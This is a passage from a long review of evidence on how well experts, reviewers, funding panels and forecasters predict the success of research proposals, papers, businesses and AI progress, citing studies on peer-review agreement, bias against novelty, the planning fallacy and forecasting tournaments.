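| All, before discussion | 53% | 0.06 |
| Confident ones, after discussion | 68% | 0.36 |
| The 92 pairs selected for the test | 77% (estimated) | 0.54 |

None of these figures measures accuracy. Nobody carried out the proposals, so nobody knows which of them would have led anywhere.

Low agreement still limits how accurate the judgments can be. If two judges err independently and agree only 53% of the time, they can each be right about 62% of the time at most. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the limit is lower. So before discussion, the typical researcher in this group was at best a weak judge of the proposals, whatever their true value.

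After discussion, agreement with the other pair was 49% across all levels of confidence, no better than before. It rose only when the researcher reported strong confidence, and the 68% figure for those judgments comes from about 60 comparisons, so the margin of error is around 12 points either way. Confidence was a useful guide to agreement here, whereas the practitioners in the web-page study were no more accurate when they felt sure.

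The 77% describes choices that were easier than usual. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. Removing the close calls makes judges look more accurate than they would in ordinary use. The figure is also an estimate, because in many of the 92 pairs no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores that might have come from different people. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

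Recordings of the discussions give some idea of why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. These mistakes are fairly easy to fix. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how things would turn out, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and more careful reading won't settle those. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

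AI models matched the researchers' choices on between about 41% and 60% of the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was narrowly above chance. Every other model scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain those results. A low score shows that a model's preferences differ from these researchers' preferences, which doesn't necessarily mean its judgment is worse. The test also doesn't measure how well models do once they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments and learned from each one, and the best model used computing time more efficiently than the human experts.

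### Judging the plan without the results

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares human judgments of research plans with something closer to an outcome, the scores reviewers gave the full papers. It extracted the plans from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, removed the results, and labelled each plan sound or unsound based on those scores. Twelve researchers then judged 327 of the plans from the hypothesis and proposed experiments alone, with one researcher per plan.

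Ho and colleagues do not state how often the two sets of verdicts matched, but the error rates they report for AI models imply the following counts.

| Conference reviewers' verdict on the full paper | Expert called the plan sound | Expert called the plan unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (119) | 69 | 50 |
| Unsound (208) | 17 | 191 |

The experts' and reviewers' verdicts matched for 260 of the 327 plans (about 80%, kappa 0.53). When they disagreed, the experts were usually stricter. They rejected 42% of the plans behind papers that reviewers later found sound, but approved only 8% of those behind papers found unsound. Perhaps good results win reviewers over, or perhaps a short plan leaves out details that would have reassured the experts. AI models given a standard prompt were more lenient, approving on average about 65% of the plans that the experts had called unsound.

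This is much better than the experts did in the study by Wen and colleagues, but the task was different and probably easier. Ho and colleagues left out papers with middling scores and papers on which the reviewers disagreed. They also took the plans from finished papers, whose authors had already had the chance to drop unproductive experiments. And soundness means only that the experiments can properly test the hypothesis, so a sound experiment may well show that the idea fails. Researchers may therefore be fairly good at spotting badly designed studies but have little ability to predict which well-designed ones will succeed.

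### Do grant scores predict later output?

Funding panels judge proposals with far more money at stake, and the results of the funded projects are public. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, compared panels' scores with the later output of a very large number of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Projects with better scores produced more publications, citations and patents, even after Li and Agha accounted for the applicants' earlier record, so the panels were not simply rewarding past success.

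Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They reanalysed the same data but kept only the projects with the best scores, reasoning that a tighter budget would now fund only these. Among these projects, the scores poorly predicted which would be the most productive.

Both findings can be true of the same panels because of range restriction. If scores and later output both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3 across all applications, the correlations within narrower groups are as follows.

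| Applications included | Correlation between score and output |
|---|---|
| All | 0.30 |
| Best-scored 40% | 0.17 |
| Best-scored 20% | 0.15 |
| Best-scored 10% | 0.13 |

The dispute is partly about which decision the scores are for. With enough projects, researchers can easily distinguish a correlation of 0.17 from zero and conclude that scores carry some information. But a correlation of 0.15 means that a panel choosing between two strong applications would pick the better one only about 55% of the time. A funder deciding between two applications near the cut-off therefore has good reason to side with Fang and colleagues. Their result doesn't show that a panel is no better than a lottery over all applications, though, because the data don't include the weak ones.

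Funding records can't be used to fill in the top row of that table, because nobody funded the rejected projects. Publications and citations are also flawed measures of outcome, because they count activity and attention. A panel that marks down unusual proposals might score nearly as well on them while missing the few proposals that matter most.

### Papers that two committees reviewed

Reviewers of a finished paper have an easier job than people judging an idea, because they can see the results. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees often reached different decisions. Wen and colleagues report that they agreed 75.8% of the time in 2021.

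If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, chance agreement is 62.5%, so 75.8% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.35. On the same assumption, each committee would have rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted, so a single acceptance is a noisy signal.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, compared reviewers' scores with the citations papers later received. They found no correlation among accepted papers. Among the rejected papers they traced to publication elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

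Range restriction could produce some of this contrast even if the reviewers judged accepted and rejected papers equally well, because the rejected papers cover a much wider range of scores. If scores correlate 0.4 with citations overall and a quarter of papers are accepted, the correlation is about 0.21 among accepted papers and 0.30 among rejected ones. If the overall correlation is 0.2, they are 0.10 and 0.15. A correlation near 0.10 is easy to miss, so finding no relationship among accepted papers is weak evidence that reviewers cannot recognise excellent work, though it does suggest that the overall relationship was not strong.

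The comparison has other complications. Authors usually revise a rejected paper before submitting it elsewhere, so the reviewers scored a different version from the one later cited. Rejected papers that never appeared anywhere have few or no citations to count, and leaving them out removes some cases where the reviewers may have been most clearly right.

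## Do evaluators mark down novel proposals?

Reviewers can judge a familiar kind of proposal by recalling how similar projects turned out. They have less evidence for judging a novel one, and scientists have long complained that reviewers respond by playing safe. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) quotes a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) who thought the funding system probably discouraged truly transformative work. But reviewers can also be too keen on novelty. In the study by Si and colleagues, AI-written ideas first scored higher for novelty than human ones and lost that lead once other reviewers saw the results.

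### Measuring novelty

Scientists use the word "novelty" loosely. *How should novelty be valued in science?* notes that it can mean anything from showing a well-known effect in a new system to testing a hypothesis nobody has proposed. Researchers who study thousands of papers need something they can count, so they usually look for unusual combinations of existing knowledge.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) used keywords to measure the novelty of grant proposals. A librarian tagged each proposal with about 12 terms from a standard medical list. The novelty score depended on the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life-science papers. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if six of them were new, the share would be 9%.

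Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used the journals that a paper cites. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields:

novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

Two journals are similar if papers tend to cite them alongside the same other journals. Wang and colleagues scored a 2001 paper that showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on an enzyme that helps control genes. The paper cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine pairs were new, including one that joined a journal on gene expression to one on clinical psychiatry. Those nine were enough to put the paper in the most novel 1% of its field. Of the papers published that year, 89% had no new pairs.

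Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for rare pairs of cited journals, including pairs that earlier papers had used. They compared how often papers cite two journals together with how often they would if citations were shuffled at random. A paper's novelty depends on its most unusual pairs and its "conventionality" on its typical pair, so a mostly ordinary paper with a few unusual pairs can score high on both.

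All three measures miss some kinds of novelty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a breakthrough can come from a new instrument, an unexpected observation or the discovery of a species, none of which requires a new combination. A routine study and a radical one on the same topic can have the same keywords, and journals are an even cruder measure because each covers many subjects. A pointless combination can also score as high as a brilliant one. Wang and colleagues excluded some pointless combinations by counting a new pair only if later papers reused it within three years, which a reviewer could not have known at the time. Their results held without this condition.

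### A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

Boudreau and colleagues ran their study within a real competition for research on hormone-related disease at a US medical school. The 142 reviewers were researchers at the school. Each read 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150 short ones and rated their likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

Going from the least to the most novel proposals was associated with a drop of 2.67 points in score, about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores. But scores rose with novelty at first, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the fall. Reviewers therefore seem to have preferred moderately novel proposals.

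Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, so the most novel proposals may have been worse in other ways. To help account for this, they used 689 scores of proposals from applicants within the university, whose records they had, and adjusted for topic, publications, citations and features of the text. They could not rule out that very novel ideas have poorer prospects on average. Nobody tracked the proposals' outcomes, so the experiment shows a penalty but not whether it was a mistake.

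Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own, with the closest reviewers scoring proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because the assignment was random, closeness itself must have caused this difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws, while its merits are plain to everyone. Self-interest looks like a weaker explanation, because reviewers protecting their own position should have been especially hard on novel proposals in their area, and they weren't.

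The choice of reviewers could change which proposals win. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores moved them an average of 32 places out of 150, compared with about 50 for two unrelated rankings. Some of this movement is probably noise. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the specialists were more discerning, but without outcomes they could not check whether the specialists were more accurate.

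They do cite a study by Li that measured outcomes. NIH committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members, the opposite of what happened at the medical school. But their decisions on those proposals also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely. Familiarity may therefore make a judge more accurate even when it makes the judge more lenient. The NIH committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, which may explain why they favored work close to their own.

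### Uncertainty and other people's criticism

Some psychologists suspect that people dislike new ideas when they feel unsure, even if they say they want creativity. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) tested this with 73 people in *The Bias Against Creativity*. They made some participants uncertain by telling them they might win extra pay in a lottery. Everyone then sorted words in a timed computer task. The uncertain group was relatively quicker to pair words like "novel" with unpleasant words such as "vomit", while the others were relatively quicker to pair them with pleasant words. When asked directly, both groups expressed similar attitudes to creativity.

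In a second experiment, 140 students each wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that every problem has several. They then rated the creativity of a running shoe that adjusts its fabric to cool the foot and prevent blisters. Those who argued for one solution rated it 5.06 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it 5.76. Mueller and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the hidden bias, but adjusting for the bias shrank the gap by only about an eighth.

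The participants were students rating a shoe, so the results may not apply to experts choosing research. They also rated how creative the idea was, not whether it would work or deserved funding, so the experiment can't show that uncertainty makes people reject good ideas. It does suggest that telling people to find the single best answer can change how they see the same idea.

Expert reviewers tend to lower their scores when others seem less impressed. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), 369 evaluators scored 97 medical research proposals. Most then saw a range of scores that the researchers had made up but attributed to other reviewers, and could revise their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

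Some of this asymmetry may come from the study's design. Reviewers who started with a high score mostly saw lower ones, and their scores had more room to fall than to rise. Reviewers who started with a middling score could see either higher or lower ones, and they lowered their scores by 0.63 or raised them by 0.56. Adjusting for the original score widened the gap slightly, to 0.66 and 0.50, but chance could still explain it.

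In their written comments, reviewers who saw lower scores wrote more about the proposal itself and looked for weaknesses they had missed. Those who saw similar or higher scores more often just said they were confident or agreed with the others. Lane and colleagues also looked at cases where the invented scores happened to match what other reviewers had really given. In these cases, reviewers lowered 25% of their scores and raised 9%, and 40% of the original winners in each of the two competitions would have lost their place.

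If novel proposals have more visible weaknesses, sharing scores will tend to hurt them. But Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the projects were or how they turned out. A reviewer who looks again after seeing a colleague's low score may find a real flaw.

### Recognition often comes late

Wang and colleagues followed about 660,000 papers published in 2001 over 15 years. They called a paper highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for new combinations, and compared these papers with similar ones that had no new combinations.

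| Outcome after 15 years | Odds for highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| In the most-cited 1% | 57% higher |
| In the most-cited 10%, not the middle 80% | 18% higher |
| In the least-cited 10%, not the middle 80% | 15% higher |
| In the top 1% for citations from their own field | No clear difference |
| In the top 1% for citations from other fields | 95% higher |

Novel papers were therefore more likely both to do very well and to do very badly. Even so, a 57% increase in the odds only raises a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% from about 1% to 1.6%, so a reviewer who expects a given novel paper not to be a great success will nearly always be right.

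Highly novel papers also took longer to succeed. In the first two years they were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they had a clear advantage only from the fourth year. Someone who checks reviewers' judgments against early citations may therefore conclude that reviewers were right to be cautious, when citations over a longer period would show the opposite. Specialists may miss some of these papers' value because most of the extra citations come from other fields.

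Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors (average recent citations per paper) about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. Leading journals may turn novel work away, or authors may not send it to them. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes research finding that, among about 700,000 publications, the more novel ones took longer to get through the publication process. The delay could reflect resistance to novelty or the time it takes to check an unfamiliar argument.

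### Highly cited papers that journals rejected

Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, describes how Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62. They rejected the 14 manuscripts that later collected the most citations, and editors turned away 12 of those without consulting outside reviewers. Generally, though, papers that reviewers had liked better later received more citations.

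The 14 rejections are less damning than they sound. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a blog post by a statistician, points out that journals accepting 6.2% of papers at random would reject any given 14 about 40% of the time:

(1 − 0.062)¹⁴ ≈ 0.41

So there is no sign that the journals were biased against these papers. But people expect leading journals to do better than chance. If the three journals had accepted future highly cited papers at a rate of 20%, about three times their usual rate, they would have missed all 14 only about 4% of the time. They may have had some ability to spot exceptional papers, but probably not a great deal. (The choice to look at 14 papers came after the results were known, so this calculation is only a rough guide.)

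Siler and colleagues didn't measure novelty, and a paper can attract many citations without being novel. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that the very best papers are hard to pick than that editors dislike new ideas. Other evidence suggests that rejections are often reasonable. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts later received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

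### Journals that favoured novelty

Teplitskiy and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a general dislike of novelty. They analysed review records for about 27,000 manuscripts, including rejected ones, from *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical-science journals. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, compared with an overall acceptance rate of 32%.

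Editors were mainly responsible for this preference. They sent novel manuscripts out for review more often. Reviewers' recommendations had little relation to novelty overall, though they slightly favoured it at the physical-science journals. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally well, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the difference was 18 points. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel papers than about others.

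The main weakness is missing data, because Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually measure novelty only for papers that some journal eventually published. This left out about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions. If the most novel rejected papers were also the hardest to publish elsewhere, the remaining data would make journals seem more receptive to novel work than they are. The researchers found similar results when they checked *Cell* manuscripts whose novelty they could measure at submission.

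The findings may also help explain why Boudreau and colleagues saw the opposite. The journals accepted the most conventional fifth of manuscripts 20 points more often than the least conventional fifth, a much larger advantage than novelty gave, although *Cell* was an exception. So a paper did best if it combined a few unusual elements with a mostly familiar base. Keyword pairs don't separate novelty from conventionality, and a proposal full of new pairs may have little that is familiar. The medical school reviewers may have marked down proposals for lacking a conventional base, as most of the journals did.

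### When is a penalty a mistake?

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects.

| Project | Chance of success | Benefit if it succeeds | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 10% | 20 units | 2.0 |
| Conventional | 80% | 2 units | 1.6 |

Judges who agree on every number in the table may still pick different projects. The conventional project is more likely to work, but the novel one has the higher expected value, which is the chance of success multiplied by the benefit. A low score for the novel project is therefore an error only if the funder wanted judges to rate expected value. The medical school asked reviewers to rate "impact", which leaves some doubt about how they should have treated the chance of failure.

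A judge may also prefer the conventional project to avoid risk. This is understandable for a funder that can afford only one project, because the novel project will do worse than the conventional one 72% of the time. But a funder choosing between 100 independent projects of each kind would do worse with the novel ones only about 26% of the time. Caution that makes sense for a small charity, or for a reviewer who fears blame for one failure, can therefore lead a large public agency to pass up novel projects that would probably do better as a group.

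Evaluators are sometimes right to doubt a novel proposal. If the novel project's real chance of success is 5%, its average benefit is 1.0 unit, and even a judge who cares only about expected value should reject it. If the project succeeds anyway, the finished paper is worth 20 units, ten times as much as a successful conventional one, and the same judge should be eager to publish it.

This is close to Gross and Bergstrom's explanation, which Teplitskiy and colleagues favour. In their model, scientists value findings that change their minds, but a finding can do this only if they doubted it beforehand. Applicants have no results to overcome that doubt, whereas researchers submitting finished papers do. Unbiased reviewers can therefore reject novel proposals and welcome novel papers. The explanation fits the contrast between the medical school and the journals, although those studies also differed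 in field and in how they measured novelty.

Most worryingly, reviewers may be unable to assess unfamiliar work. A novel project might have a 10% chance of success, but a reviewer who doesn't understand the method might put it at 5% and reject the project for what looks like a sound reason. Boudreau and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation. They argue that if the low scores reflected the real prospects of novel proposals, the scores should also have varied more, because such projects have more varied outcomes. This argument isn't decisive, because accurate scores could all be similarly low if reviewers can't tell in advance which novel projects will be the rare successes.

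Later citations don't settle whether a general penalty for novelty is a mistake. In the data of Wang and colleagues, highly novel papers received about 16% more citations on average than comparable papers, which suggests that such a penalty is a mistake, but the data cover only published papers. Novel projects that failed early or never found a journal are missing, and if journals hold novel work to a higher standard, the novel papers they accept would be unusually good.

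A funder could test its reviewers by recording their scores, funding some of the low-scoring novel proposals at random and following them for a decade or more. It would need to fund many, since even 100 could leave the answer unclear. Seven successes out of 100 would be about equally likely whether the true chance of success was 5%, which would mean the reviewers were right to reject the proposals, or 10%, which would mean they were wrong.

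## How well do people foresee the fate of plans, ventures and public events?

Reviewers of grants and papers judge other people's work from a written account. People planning their own projects know much more, including what they intend to do and how much time they have. Even so, they usually expect to finish sooner than they do.

### Plans

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long both academic and everyday tasks would take them. In one case, according to Changing Minds' *Planning fallacy*, students expected to finish a thesis in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, about 64% longer.

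The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer in the past. *Backward planning* cites studies in which people underestimated the time they needed for a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

Buehler and colleagues found that people concentrated on how they would carry out the task rather than on how earlier tasks had gone. People also explained past delays in ways that made the delays seem irrelevant. For example, a student whose last essay was late because of a broken computer may reason that the new one works. Even if it does, the next delay will probably have a different cause.

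People did not underestimate how long others would take, so an outsider may give a more realistic date. But this doesn't show that outsiders can tell which projects will run late, which is what someone choosing between plans needs to know.

People take what psychologists call the inside view when they predict from the details of a plan, and the outside view when they predict from how similar cases turned out. A student taking the inside view of a thesis might allow 10 days for reading, 8 for analysis and 12 for writing, or 30 in total. Theses tend to take 64% longer than students expect, so the outside view suggests 49 days.

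Extra detail can make a plan more convincing without making it more likely to succeed. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going as intended, the chance that all ten will do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Each step looks reassuring on its own, even though something will probably go wrong. Writing down an eleventh step that the project needed all along makes the plan look more thorough but doesn't change the project's chance of success. Early finishes don't offset delays, because a two-day step can finish at most two days early but can run over by weeks. Detailed planning does help when it leads someone to notice a problem and fix it.

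The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about the current one. This works well for theses, because thousands of students have written them. For an unusual project, someone first has to decide which past projects count as similar, and the estimate may depend heavily on that choice.

Forecasts for large public projects show similar errors. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies infrastructure, found that costs usually exceeded official forecasts and that new railways usually carried fewer passengers than planners had predicted. But he argues that promoters often understate costs and overstate demand to win approval. If so, their forecasts don't reveal what they expected.

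Selection can also produce overruns without optimism or dishonesty. Suppose ten contractors estimate the cost of a bridge that would cost any of them 100 million. Their estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of 20 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 69 million, so a government that always accepts the lowest one will see costs run about 45% over the accepted estimates. Selection can't explain the late theses, because nobody chose the students for their short estimates.

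### Businesses and inventions

In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone (2019) compared judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition with predictions from economists' simple models and from machine learning. The judges' scores were uncorrelated with the businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later.

According to a World Bank post about the study, McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and non-winners separately because the winners' grants could have helped their businesses grow. This narrowed the range of scores in each group, and the competition had already screened out some applicants before anyone submitted a business plan. The judges may therefore have had some skill that the analysis could not detect, though a strong relationship between scores and outcomes would probably still have been visible.

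A few facts about the entrepreneurs did help somewhat to predict success. Men in their 30s who scored highly on a Raven test, which measures reasoning with visual patterns, were more likely to succeed. The test alone often predicted success as well as the economists' models or machine learning did. Comparing the judges' scores with the test scores is slightly unfair to the judges, because splitting the entrants into winners and non-winners probably narrowed the range of judges' scores more. But no method predicted well. Machine learning used many more facts and did no better, which suggests that much of what determined success was not in the data.

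Experts seem to judge some kinds of new business more accurately than others. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, analysed ratings of 537 new ventures by 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives. The experts read short summaries and did not meet the founders. The founders never learned the ratings, so the ratings could not encourage or discourage them. The experts could distinguish better ventures from worse ones, even when the analysis accounted for the characteristics stated in the summaries. But they could do this effectively only in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices.

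In an earlier version of the study, Scott and colleagues found no evidence that experts could judge consumer websites or business software. They attributed the experts' better results in other sectors to ventures there having documented intellectual capital and working in fields that depend on research. Scientific or industry knowledge was not critical to the experts' collective accuracy, so the experts probably weren't succeeding by checking the science. Perhaps demand is easier to foresee for a medical device that treats a known illness than for a website that depends on people's tastes.

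Some experts could also predict which inventions would reach the market. *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* (Åstebro and Elhedhli, 2006) studied experts who assessed each project on 37 characteristics. The experts looked for both strengths and critical flaws, then used their judgment to combine these assessments into a forecast.

Åstebro and Elhedhli found that a simple rule, which counts an invention's good and bad marks separately, reproduced 91.8% of the experts' correct forecasts. A rule that used only the difference between the two counts would treat an invention with 15 good marks and 10 bad ones the same as one with 6 good marks and 1 bad one. Keeping the counts separate allows a rule to reject the first invention for having too many flaws.

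Åstebro and Elhedhli tested the rule on later projects that they had not used to build it, and it predicted 86.0% of the outcomes correctly. That figure is the rule's accuracy, not the experts', and how impressive it is depends on the base rate. People who can tell better ideas from worse ones may also still misjudge their chances of success. HEC Paris, a business school, reports that evaluation panels in Canada frequently overestimated the chances of early-stage ideas, especially when uncertainty was high.

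Several differences may explain why the invention experts did better than the Nigerian judges. The experts had to predict only whether a product would reach the market, while the judges' scores had to predict how well a business would be doing three years later. The experts' checklist also made them consider each possible flaw. An advice service for inventors probably sees many ideas with fatal defects, whereas the competition had already screened its entrants. Similarly, experts on AI research were fairly good at recognising badly designed studies but had little success picking the better of two published methods.

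### Politics and society

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed deeply about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events over many years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than they would have done by giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extend recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one theory.

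Simple rules are hard to beat when change is rare. Suppose each of many governments has a 5% chance of falling in a given year. Someone who always says "5%" will have a Brier score of about 0.05. An analyst who can describe in detail how each government might collapse, and so always says "30%", will score 0.11, more than twice as bad. A detailed account of a collapse can make it seem more likely than the record of similar cases suggests, just as a detailed plan can make a project seem more likely to succeed.

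The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested social scientists on the subjects they study. During the Covid-19 pandemic, teams forecast monthly changes over a year in American social trends, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and prejudice. On average they did no better than simple statistical rules, such as predicting the historical average, and on most subjects they were not clearly better than members of the public. Teams that used past data and simple models tended to do better. The pandemic may have made that year unusually hard to predict.

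Large groups of forecasters have a better record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched how often events occurred, though they were biased in some very important areas. Good calibration doesn't show how well the forecasts distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

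### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Some questions concerned technology over the next few years, and 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved. The institute's review of them, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports these average probabilities for four results that AI systems later achieved.

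| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The same general improvement in AI models lay behind all four results, so the superforecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, their probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

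The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Experts' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and superforecasters' median was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while experts had forecast $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

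Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicts no change or a rule that extends the current trend. The median of their forecasts was substantially more accurate, and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many questions suited these rules because the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

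The tournament also asked about risks up to 2100. People's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with how large they thought those risks were. So far, then, a good short-run record is little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to believe.

Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed 339 experts monthly, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, and the survey also covers superforecasters and the public. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the forecasts with what happened. The table also uses two of the institute's reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update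 Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Median expert in 2025: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems | Median expert in late 2025: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert | Median expert in spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
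| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming score is a rough measure. According to a comment under the institute's report, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would make the experts' error larger.

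Todd's own forecasts for the two sets of problems were also too low, for two main reasons that Todd gives. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also gave too little weight to how benchmark scores can keep doubling. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, someone who looks at the two-point gain may expect 6% next, but continued doubling would give 8%, then 16%, then 32%.

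The panel has since raised its expectations slightly. The institute asked its members to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

The forecasters were especially far off about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for each of these seven problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

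The panel's forecasts were less pessimistic. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2030. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave a higher estimate of 40%. He first took the outside view. The problems were roughly 100 years old on average and mathematicians had solved only one, which suggested very slow progress. But he gave more weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be about a year and a half from solving one.

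Past attempts by human mathematicians turned out to be a poor guide to what AI could do. AI's recent results on hard mathematics tests would have suggested much faster progress. Mayland considered these results too, but did not know how relevant they were to problems that need long and original thought.

Some of the low probabilities may reflect the rules for settling the question. The Clay institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027. That forecast may still score well, even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Anyone who reads a forecast based mostly on prize rules as an opinion about AI's mathematical ability will misjudge the forecaster.

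### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes extremely rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the scenario, the best AI models score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark that METR's maintainers examined. The best actual score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted a score of 88% on this benchmark by the end of 2025, but the result was 81%.

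Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider economy have been more accurate than forecasts of what AI can do. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

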